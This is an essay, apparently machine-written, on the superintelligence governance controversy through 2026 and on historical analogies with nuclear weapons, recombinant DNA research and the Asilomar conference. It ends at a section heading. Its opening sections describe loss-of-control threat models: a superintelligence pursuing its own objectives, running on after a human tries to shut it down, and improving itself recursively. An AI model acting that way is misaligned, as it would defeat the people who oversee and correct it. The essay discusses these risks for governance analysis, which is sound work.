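# Superintelligence and earlier technology controversies: what nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and stem-cell research suggest for governance

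## The controversy over superintelligence and the debates it is compared with

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly all fields. Nobody has built it yet, but several of the largest AI companies are trying to. Since 2023, scientists, politicians and a growing part of the public have argued over whether governments should allow it. People on all sides cite precedents, including the disputes over nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and stem-cell research.

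### What the word means

Campaigners and companies define superintelligence slightly differently. The *Statement on Superintelligence* is an appeal from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Its preamble describes systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". In the press release for the appeal, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin requires only "most cognitive tasks", a threshold that a machine could reach much sooner.

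Human-level AI, which the industry usually calls artificial general intelligence or AGI, would match people across the full range of tasks without far surpassing the best of them. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* ranks it between "narrow" AI and superintelligence, and classes today's systems as narrow, single-task tools. That classification is out of date, because a single model now writes software, drafts letters and does research mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, while working with the company's Claude model. The progressive news site Common Dreams described the alarm that followed. Today's AI is therefore general, but it is not superintelligent, because it does not far surpass the best human minds in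 virtually every field.

Lawmakers need a definition of superintelligence that is easier to test than a comparison with the best human minds. According to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the sponsors of one bill to ban superintelligence define it by a system's abilities, including speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission, and continuing to run when a human tries to shut it down. A system could plausibly do some of these things long before it outclassed humanity at everything else.

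American official usage has made the word still more ambiguous. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order, reproduced in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the legal meaning of the old one, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, including spam filters. When Trump calls the United States the world leader in superintelligence, he is therefore talking about AI that already exists. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found departments using both terms on the same web page.

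### Why some people fear it and others do not

Most of the fear concerns loss of control. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, laid out the argument in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026. Engineers train a modern AI system on enormous amounts of data rather than writing it line by line, and the result is opaque even to them. Miotti cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people understand perhaps three per cent of what goes on inside a model. The companies are also making their systems more autonomous and removing humans from their development. Miotti argues that a superintelligent system, unlike a nuclear weapon, would pursue objectives of its own without anyone having to launch it, and that no army or security service could stop it. Competition makes matters worse, since a company that found a way to stay in control could not prevent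 a less careful rival from going ahead.

People in the AI industry share some of these concerns. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. Meta is trying to build superintelligence, and the statistician Will Fithian pointed out in Common Dreams that Wang did not offer to slow that work down.

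Another fear, that power will become concentrated, assumes instead that people can control a superintelligence. Whoever controlled the first one might then hold an advantage that nobody else could check. Buteau, in *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*, describes this as a temporary monopoly in the hands of a few executives, officials or states. Technical progress on control would ease the fear of losing control but not the fear of concentrated power. It might even increase the latter, because a machine that reliably obeys is more useful to someone who wants to rule.

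A veteran of the computer industry answered Miotti in Persuasion, arguing that intelligence is a loose bundle of skills, not a quantity on which machines could overtake people. Programs have helped to write programs since the first high-level languages, the veteran wrote, and almost every process of improvement eventually levels off. The veteran also saw no reason to think that software will develop its own goals, let alone murderous ones, and argued that the systems that might help someone design a virus might also help others design the vaccine.

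The first of these objections is more a criticism of the word "superintelligence" than a reason to doubt the danger. A system that beat every human at hacking, persuasion and weapons design would be alarming even if each skill had to be measured separately. The point about levelling off is probably right, but it gives no reason to expect the plateau to be anywhere near human ability. The disagreement about goals is harder to resolve. Both sides are extrapolating from weaker systems to ones that do not exist, and it is hard to see what observation made today would require either side to change its mind.

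### Four positions

Miotti wants governments to prohibit superintelligence by international agreement, mainly because he sees no technical method for people to keep control of something vastly smarter than themselves. He also thinks a ban could be enforced for now, because advanced chips depend on a few firms (TSMC in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands, Nvidia in the United States) and because the data centres that train the largest models draw as much power as small cities and are visible on satellite images. Better algorithms and smaller hardware could make a ban unenforceable within years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty along these lines, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict the more dangerous research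 while leaving current applications in use.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, would rather delay superintelligence until it can be built safely. He heads the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios. In its *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments put off superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which the group recommends but does not forecast. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, his main reason is that superintelligence is probably only a few years away and every default path through it is unsafe; a verified deal between the two countries is the least bad plan he knows of. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the deal has to be mutual because American analysts in the scenario expect China to carry on if the United States slows down alone. Kokotajlo does not want to give up the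 benefits of superintelligence. "We're not exactly de-growthers," he told Semafor, and he thinks that even a slowed-down world economy might double in size every year.

In practice, prohibiting superintelligence differs little from slowing it down. The prohibition in the Future of Life Institute's statement would end once certain conditions were met, and one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, insisted in Hardin's release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The two camps differ in their default outcome. If superintelligence is never proven safe, the prohibition would be permanent, whereas Kokotajlo's plan has a year in which superintelligence is supposed to arrive.

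Trump is the most powerful advocate of building first under light rules. In September 2026, a day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that there might be some guardrails but named none. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed any global regulation that would hold the technology back, though he added that its "bad elements" needed careful handling (The Daily Jagran, 2026, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*).

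David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the AI chiefs that if they did not want superintelligence they could simply agree not to build it. This ignores the problem they say they have, which is that other companies and countries would also have to stop. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that he would favour a pause if they did. The British peer Hunt quotes this remark in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* as a reason for governments to step in. Much of the dispute between the president and the people who want to slow down therefore depends on whether China would make such a deal and keep it.

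Finally, some people regard the idea of superintelligence as a distraction. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, O'Shaughnessy (2023) argued that attention and political capital are scarce, and that talk of superintelligence diverts them to hypothetical systems while existing ones spread disinformation and treat people unfairly. His best example was the voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023. They applied only to models more powerful than any then in use, so they largely exempted the products the companies were already selling. He also worried that the subject would move into security forums where civil-rights groups are not represented.

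Later events have weakened part of O'Shaughnessy's case. He doubted that more data and computing power would continue to bring gains, but less than three years later, as Miotti recounts in Persuasion, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from wide release because of its unprecedented capacity for cyberattacks. His argument about priorities still holds, because a government can neglect present harms whether or not superintelligence is near. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein goes further. She wrote in November 2026 that there was no risk of superintelligence coming, and that the danger lay in the people who control the software. Her view is close to that of people who fear concentrated power, except that she thinks ordinary AI is enough to concentrate it.

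### From expert worry to election issue

The public controversy can be dated fairly clearly to 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. In a footnote, the organisers listed earlier cases in which, they said, society had "hit pause": human cloning, changes to the human germline, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and eugenics. The letter gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

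Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research. The statement contained no demand, which must have made it easier for people building the technology to sign. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that AI researchers needed to have the conversations nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb. By September, as O'Shaughnessy noted with some unease, superintelligence had come up in congressional hearings, a UN Security Council meeting and remarks by the British prime minister.

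These were still arguments among experts and officials. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered an appeal with wider support. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories in 2023 had wanted experts to certify that AI was safe, but the new statement would also give the public a say in whether superintelligence was built at all. Its signatories included Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon; Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser; evangelical leaders; a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and five Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called them the broadest group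 ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. By August 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted 134,015 signatures.

In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the AI issue before voters was mostly data centres. AI companies had been building them across the country, and residents objected to the electricity bills, the water use and the loss of farmland. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). However, *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio alone and that some were zoning or approval rules, not bans. Democrats won both houses of Congress. They also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from the Republicans with platforms that included a hard line on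 data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

It is harder to say how far AI decided any of this. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found in its exit poll that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found AI last on his list, with one per cent naming it as what drove their vote. The two polls probably asked different things. A voter can count data centres among several major concerns but name the cost of living as the most important. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) observed that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day had records friendly to the AI industry. But Republicans in general did badly that year, so this is weak evidence that their stance on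 AI lost them their seats.

Both camps in the industry spent heavily on the midterms. Public First, which favours stricter rules and has money from Anthropic and Amodei, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation and is backed by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. As NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* explains, many of those 41 were running in safe seats, so the win rates are weak evidence of which message voters preferred.

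Superintelligence itself was not on any ballot. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily thought that wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw data centres, and Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, met voters who felt that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. A politician could direct this diffuse discontent at superintelligence or at electricity prices, and Senator Bernie Sanders has tried to do both. Within weeks of the election he was calling on the new majority to halt data centres nationwide, pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

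### The earlier controversies

Opposing sides draw on the same history. Hunt cites Cold War arms treaties and Britain's early rules on in vitro fertilisation to show that governments can restrain a technology in time. The reply to Miotti in Persuasion lists nuclear energy and recombinant DNA among inventions, going back to the printing press, that societies managed with ordinary standards and regulators. Four cases are most relevant to superintelligence.

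In 1945 some scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs objected to dropping them on Japanese cities without warning. Over the following decades governments and campaigners argued over whether an international body should control nuclear technology, whether to build the far stronger hydrogen bomb, whether to test nuclear weapons in the open air, and which states should be allowed to have them.

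Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers have joined from different organisms. In 1973, molecular biologists began arguing over whether bacteria carrying it might escape and cause disease, and over which experiments to permit. City councils and members of Congress soon joined the debate.

Farmers in the United States began growing genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996. Within a few years Europeans were arguing over whether the food was safe, how the plants would affect the countryside and whether shops had to label the products.

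In 1998, researchers in Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue of the body. They had to destroy embryos a few days old to obtain them. Over the next decade, Americans in particular argued over whether this was morally permissible and whether taxpayers should fund it.

The controversy over superintelligence could stall, with no binding decision while the companies keep building. It could split, with parties or churches lining up against each other, or radicalise, with some of the people involved coming to accept violence. Or it could settle into rules that most of those involved can tolerate. Which of these outcomes do the earlier disputes suggest is likely, and what should governments do in each case?

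## What a historical analogy can show

A historical analogy is an inference from a past case to a present one. The reasoning is that if a past case had certain features and ended in a certain outcome, a present case with the same features will probably end the same way. The organisers of the 2023 pause letter gave only the first part of such an inference when they listed human cloning and eugenics among the things on which society had "hit pause". Readers could conclude for themselves that society can pause AI too.

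An analogy can lead to a false conclusion even when everything said about the two cases is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), someone arguing by analogy may want to show that the conclusion has some degree of probability, or merely that it deserves investigation. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they were inhabited. His argument is a respectable reason to look for life on Mars, but it is nearly worthless as an estimate of the chance of finding any.

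### Which features count

The number of similarities is a poor guide to an analogy's strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Yet nobody would infer that congruent line segments gather in groups because swans of the same colour do. A similarity can even weaken the case. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some reason to think that life might exist on Mars. Mars is colder today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, and so more like Antarctica, but cold is bad for life. The warmer Mars of the past is therefore the better candidate, even though it is less similar.

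The philosopher Paul Bartha proposes two conditions for a plausible argument by analogy. In the past case, there must be a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome. There must also be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the present case, with no critical difference to break it. The connection need not always be a known cause. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and guessed correctly that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too, without knowing how this property was linked to the other twelve. Franklin could test his guess by experiment, but historians usually have a handful of cases and no way to repeat them, so a historical analogy normally depends on an account of what caused what.

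What recombinant DNA research suggests about AI depends on why the biologists paused. They warned about their own experiments and then stopped some of them for a time. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research institute RAND, attributes their success largely to their being a fairly small community with shared norms, arguing about a narrow set of technical risks. If that is right, the warnings were not enough by themselves, and the similar warnings AI researchers have given about their own work are weak evidence that a pause is coming. If the biologists had instead stopped mainly for fear of legislation, the episode would suggest that AI companies might pause whenever Congress looked ready to act.

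People who cite a precedent are committed to a causal claim, though they rarely spell it out. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis* makes this point about comparisons between the war in Ukraine and the Munich agreement of 1938. Anyone who draws the comparison assumes that the factors that settled the outcome then are also present now, and that the differences, such as Nazi Germany's lack of nuclear weapons, are unimportant. That assumption may be defensible, but it is much harder to defend than simply saying that the two situations are alike.

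### Metaphors, legal precedents and base rates

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another without committing the speaker to a prediction. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" describes AI development as a race with a finish line and a single winner. It becomes part of an analogy once someone argues that China will keep building AI regardless of what the United States does, because the Soviet Union kept building nuclear weapons. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds between different things, whether or not the things themselves are similar. The argument can therefore work even though an AI model is very different from a warhead, because two governments might each fear being second to have either one.

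Lawyers also reason from earlier cases. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill because of a dead snail in her ginger beer. The manufacturer could have foreseen the harm, and she had no chance to inspect the contents. Another court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. The principle did not help a workman injured by a defective crane, because of a critical difference: he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. But courts follow precedents partly because the law obliges them to. No government is obliged to treat AI as an earlier one treated uranium, so a historical "precedent" for AI policy has only as much force as the causal argument behind it.

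A base rate is the share of cases in a class that ended in a given way. Someone who knows that most bills introduced in Congress fail can predict that the next one will probably fail without knowing why the others did. Easwaran, reviewing Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, remarks that arguments by analogy are much weaker than statistical ones, and that people typically use them in fields they do not yet understand well enough for anything better. Superintelligence is such a field. There is no long list of comparable technologies from which to calculate a base rate, and people would disagree about which ones belonged on it.

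### How officials have used the past

Scholars have studied the misuse of analogies most closely in decisions about war. At Munich, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and within a year Europe was at war. American leaders concluded that they must resist aggressors early and, if necessary, by force. *Perils of Reasoning by Historical Analogy* (Record, 1998) argues that this lesson helped take the United States into Vietnam. After the defeat there, the next generation concluded that the country should stay out of other countries' civil wars, so an official could find support in recent history for either policy.

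The analogies may not have driven the decisions. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) used interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to study US decisions about Vietnam in 1965. He argues that leaders use analogies to think a decision through, not merely to justify it afterwards, and that comparisons with Korea, Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu can explain what the Americans chose. Record gives more weight to domestic politics, since President Johnson feared that voters would punish him for abandoning South Vietnam. These explanations are difficult to separate, because a president who feared that backlash would also have had a motive to find Munich persuasive.

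An analogy can also help to bring about the outcome it predicts. The Atlantic Council argues that American policymakers' view of Afghanistan as another Vietnam contributed to the war's catastrophic end. Similarly, if officials conclude from Cold War history that a rival will never accept limits on AI, they may not propose any, and there will be no agreement even if the rival would have accepted one.

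Harvard professors Richard Neustadt and Ernest May wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986) to help officials avoid such mistakes. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes their main exercises. Before discussing what to do, officials list what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When someone offers an analogy, they write down the likenesses and differences, and May advised more discussion if they could not find at least three of each. They also put odds on the outcomes they expect and ask what new evidence would change their minds, which Neustadt and May called Alexander's question.

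Neustadt and May's favourite example of good practice was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped to dissuade him from ordering one. The advisers also considered the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade, but dropped them as less instructive. The crisis ended peacefully, but that does not prove the reasoning was good, because people can make a sound decision while drawing a bad analogy. Neustadt and May supported Truman's initial decision to defend South Korea in 1950 but criticised the false analogies he drew, as The New York Review of Books noted in its review of their book.

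These exercises would improve many discussions of AI, but a list of likenesses and differences does not show which ones matter. Reid could easily have passed the test of three likenesses. Alexander's question is more demanding because someone who expects superintelligence to follow the path of recombinant DNA would have to say in advance what evidence would count against that view, such as several leading companies publicly agreeing that the risk was serious and none of them stopping.

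### The nuclear analogy and the objection that AI is too different

Researchers on AI governance draw on nuclear history more than on most other sources. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that do so. She searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and policy papers, then followed up their references. She included only works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she took to cover the Cold War. She left out those that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

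She sorted the works into four problem areas:

- **The early development of a powerful technology.** Several studies examine the years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first bomb test in 1945, including the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to keep research secret.
- **International security and strategy.** These works borrow ideas such as deterrence, though most scholars reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon.
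- **International institutions and agreements.** Many of them discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites, as a possible model.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** Here the models are the licensing of nuclear power stations, the reporting of accidents and the rules on who pays for them. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic.

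"The nuclear analogy" is several analogies to different periods and institutions. Someone could reject an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency and still think that AI companies should report accidents as nuclear operators do.

In Bartha's terms, a difference between AI and nuclear weapons counts against a particular analogy only if it breaks the connection on which a specific lesson depends. Critics who think the two differ too much for any comparison to be useful note that AI is mostly software, with countless civilian uses, and that private companies lead its development, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware that depends on scarce materials. The ease of copying software, for example, might ruin a plan to stop powerful models from spreading but have no bearing on whether accident reports make an industry safer.

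The critics can also oversimplify nuclear history. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, discusses the claim that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses and that AI lacks one. She replies that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centred on disagreements about where that line lay. She also doubts that the shock of Hiroshima simply convinced world leaders to stop the bomb from spreading. Several important figures thought they could not prevent its spread, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to set up.

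Hatz responds to the critics that researchers use the analogy for several purposes that do not need close similarity. They draw concepts and theories from it, and use it to warn against policies that failed and to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. She concedes that these uses benefit from some similarity, but argues that they need less of it than copying a nuclear policy would.

Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* distinguishes conceptual analogies from predictive ones, and Hatz's reply seems right for the conceptual ones. One proposal in her review adapts mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. In the AI version, rivals hold back from a bid for dominance through superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. A strategist can use the idea of deterrence to state this proposal clearly even if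 AI is very unlike a missile. But whether deterrence would work depends partly on whether a government could detect a rival's project in time, and we cannot determine that from the Cold War.

A warning drawn from a historical analogy needs as much relevant similarity between the cases as a recommendation does. Some of the reviewed authors conclude from the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, that rivals will reject an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. That prediction holds only if the cause of the earlier failure is present again. Another reviewed work infers from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that the secrets of advanced AI would leak even under wartime security, leaving little time for last-minute safety research. This may well be true, but it depends on how AI secrets compare with bomb designs.

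Hatz also says that the differences can be instructive, since it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is useful, but most of the evidence for it comes from facts about AI. An engineer can explain that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material without knowing any diplomatic history, though the history does give people a reason to ask about detection.

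The argument about imagination depends least on similarity between the cases. The physicist Niels Bohr was able to urge international control of atomic energy on Churchill and Roosevelt, which shows that serious people can put a radical proposal to heads of government. His example is little evidence of whether governments will adopt one. Hatz's reply therefore justifies studying nuclear history as a source of ideas, but the objection still has force against forecasts. Anyone predicting that the argument over superintelligence will stall or end in a treaty has to identify what produced that outcome before and check that it is present now.

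Her sample also cannot show how often such predictions succeed. People who think nuclear history is irrelevant to AI have little reason to write a paper drawing lessons from it, so, unsurprisingly, most of the works in the review found it useful.

### Matching the model to the conditions

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares AI with nuclear technology for its risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its economic effects and with earlier waves of computing for the way it spreads. These analogies lead to different policies, from outside audits and export controls to retraining and competition law. Using several analogies avoids fixation on a single case, but he does not say which should prevail when their policies conflict, as export controls and open standards might.

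Vermeer goes further towards an answer by attaching conditions to each model. He compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, which he chose mainly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways. His classification looks like this:

| Technology | Security or safety risks | Dual use (civilian and military) | High barriers to competing in development | Controllable physical assets |
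|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Decreasing over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The entry for genetic engineering describes the mid-1970s, and Vermeer warns that biotechnology and the threats from it have changed since then.

Vermeer derives three scenarios from these cases. If AI threatens broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor, then parts of the nuclear model may suit it, perhaps including an international agency. If it poses minimal risks, governments could leave most decisions to private bodies that set standards by consensus, as they have with the internet. If it is dangerous but has few barriers to entry, he prefers an approach closer to the one used for genetic engineering, in which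 trusted scientific organisations help researchers agree on norms.

He is wary of using encryption as a model for that last scenario. American export controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but determined users still obtained it, and there is some evidence that American software companies lost business to foreign ones. The controls also encouraged standards with deliberately weak settings for export, and in 2023 researchers were still finding security holes linked to that practice.

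Stating the lessons in this conditional form improves them because it shows what would make each one stop applying. The most advanced AI currently seems closest to the nuclear case because developing it takes enormous amounts of money and specialised chips. If people could build equally dangerous models on ordinary computers, physical controls would be much less useful, and governance would have to follow a different historical example.

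Vermeer's conditions are still quite uncertain, because four yes-or-no features can combine in sixteen ways and he has only four technologies. Nuclear technology combined high barriers, controllable materials and a broad consensus that it was dangerous, so we cannot tell from its history alone which of these a control regime could do without. He acknowledges that his list is incomplete and that the international environment is now very different.

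### The controversies people remember

Even a careful comparison may start from a biased set of cases. A dispute that ends in a treaty or a famous conference leaves behind documents, anniversaries and people who want to tell the story, while one that fades as the technology spreads may leave very little. People who choose precedents from memory will therefore overestimate how often controversies end in binding limits.

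Suppose someone remembers ten technology controversies, four of which ended in binding limits. A simple way to estimate the chance that the next one will too is Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With *s* successes in *n* cases, the estimate is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which here is 5/12, or about 42 per cent. This is correct if every possible underlying rate seemed equally likely at the start and the next case is drawn from the same class as the others.

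Suppose that people remember the controversies without binding limits only half as often as the others. The six remembered cases of this kind then represent twelve, so the full record contains sixteen cases. The estimate falls to 5/18, or about 28 per cent, even though no individual case has changed.

The bias could also run the other way, because some failures are notorious. If people remembered failures twice as often, the six failures would count as only three, and the estimate would rise to 5/9, or about 56 per cent. Even without bias, ten cases under the same assumptions give a 95 per cent range for the underlying rate of roughly 17 to 69 per cent. Ten controversies are too few to support a precise forecast, and most discussions of superintelligence use fewer.

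Makrehchi observes that earlier technological upheavals all eventually became governable through new norms and institutions. That record is somewhat reassuring about ordinary disruption, but it is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because if an earlier technology had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to record it.

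## Warnings and voluntary pauses by the scientists themselves

Scientists have often warned about their own work, and in 1974 some biologists went further and voluntarily paused part of it. In a voluntary pause, the people doing the work agree to stop temporarily without any law compelling them. Under secrecy, the work continues and only the results are hidden, while under regulation an outside authority can punish anyone who carries on. These distinctions are less clear in practice. A funding agency that withdraws grants from rule-breakers passes no law, but its grantees have little choice but to comply.

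### Nuclear physicists before and after the bomb

News of nuclear fission came out of Germany in December 1938, and from the following spring Leo Szilard urged physicists to stop publishing new findings on it. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, colleagues eager for credit refused. Szilard then suggested that they submit their papers as usual, to record who had found what first, and that editors hold back the sensitive ones until it was safe to print them. Some journals agreed to do this.

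In the Soviet Union, Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that papers on fission were disappearing from the American journal *Physical Review*. They took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible and pressed Moscow harder to take the matter seriously. Silence is informative only when researchers had been publishing openly, so the effect would probably be weaker for AI companies, which already keep many of their methods secret. A company may reveal more by suddenly withholding a model it was about to release.

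Szilard wanted the research itself to continue. In August 1939 he and Eugene Wigner drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of nuclear weapons. A pause would probably have failed. By the end of April 1939 the German education ministry was banning uranium exports and holding a secret meeting on military uses of fission, the Japanese government had begun its own study, and several British physicists were urging their government to secure uranium ore from the Belgian Congo.

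By 1945 the scientists were arguing about how to use the weapon. James Franck, a Nobel laureate at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, chaired a committee that included Szilard. In June its members urged the War Department to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it on Japan. They argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race and that the United States would lose the trust it needed for an international agreement. Four senior physicists advising the government, including Robert Oppenheimer, replied that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war. In July Szilard gathered about 70 signatures for a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first seen detailed terms of surrender and refused them. The petition did not reach Truman before the attack on Hiroshima.

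These scientists had very little leverage, because the army owned the bomb and the scientists had nearly finished building it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany was no longer seriously trying to build a bomb, and the project continued without him. After the war, the Federation of Atomic Scientists had some success lobbying for civilian control of nuclear technology. The FBI and the House Un-American Activities Committee then pursued its members with selective leaks and accusations of communist sympathies.

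### The recombinant DNA pause

Molecular biologists raised objections before anyone had done the experiments they feared most. In the early 1970s Paul Berg of Stanford was planning to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in mice, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and then put the combined DNA into the bacterium *E. coli*. Because some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, Robert Pollack and other researchers worried that the altered bacteria might escape and give laboratory workers cancer. Berg decided not to put the DNA into *E. coli*.

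In 1973 a group of scientists asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and Berg came to lead the resulting committee. Its open letter appeared in *Science*, *Nature* and the academy's *Proceedings* in the summer of 1974. The committee asked researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give a strain of bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin production that it did not naturally have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The committee asked only for caution in experiments that put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. It also asked for an advisory body at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and an international meeting early the next year. Most genetics research could continue as before, which must have made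 the request easier to accept, and researchers largely complied.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. About 140 people came, mostly biologists, with some lawyers and physicians. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk:

| Estimated risk | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Those whose hazards scientists could assess accurately and expected to be minimal, such as joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
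| Low | New combinations that, on the available evidence, would not behave differently in the environment, cause much worse disease or prevent treatment |
| Moderate | Combinations with some probability of causing serious disease or ecological damage, including work with animal viruses |
| High | Combinations whose effects on laboratory workers, the public or the environment might be severe |
| Too dangerous for existing precautions | Copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and large-scale work that could make harmful products |

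Some precautions were physical, such as safety hoods and rooms kept at low air pressure so that nothing would drift out. Others were biological, chiefly the use of bacteria too delicate to survive outside the laboratory. Each kind could partly substitute for the other. As safer bacteria became available, some experiments with animal viruses could move to simpler laboratories. This gave researchers a practical reason to develop safer organisms, because it allowed them to do work they wanted to do.

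In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based mainly on the Asilomar recommendations for the researchers it funded. The guidelines were not law, but a scientist who ignored them could lose a grant.

### Who governed the research

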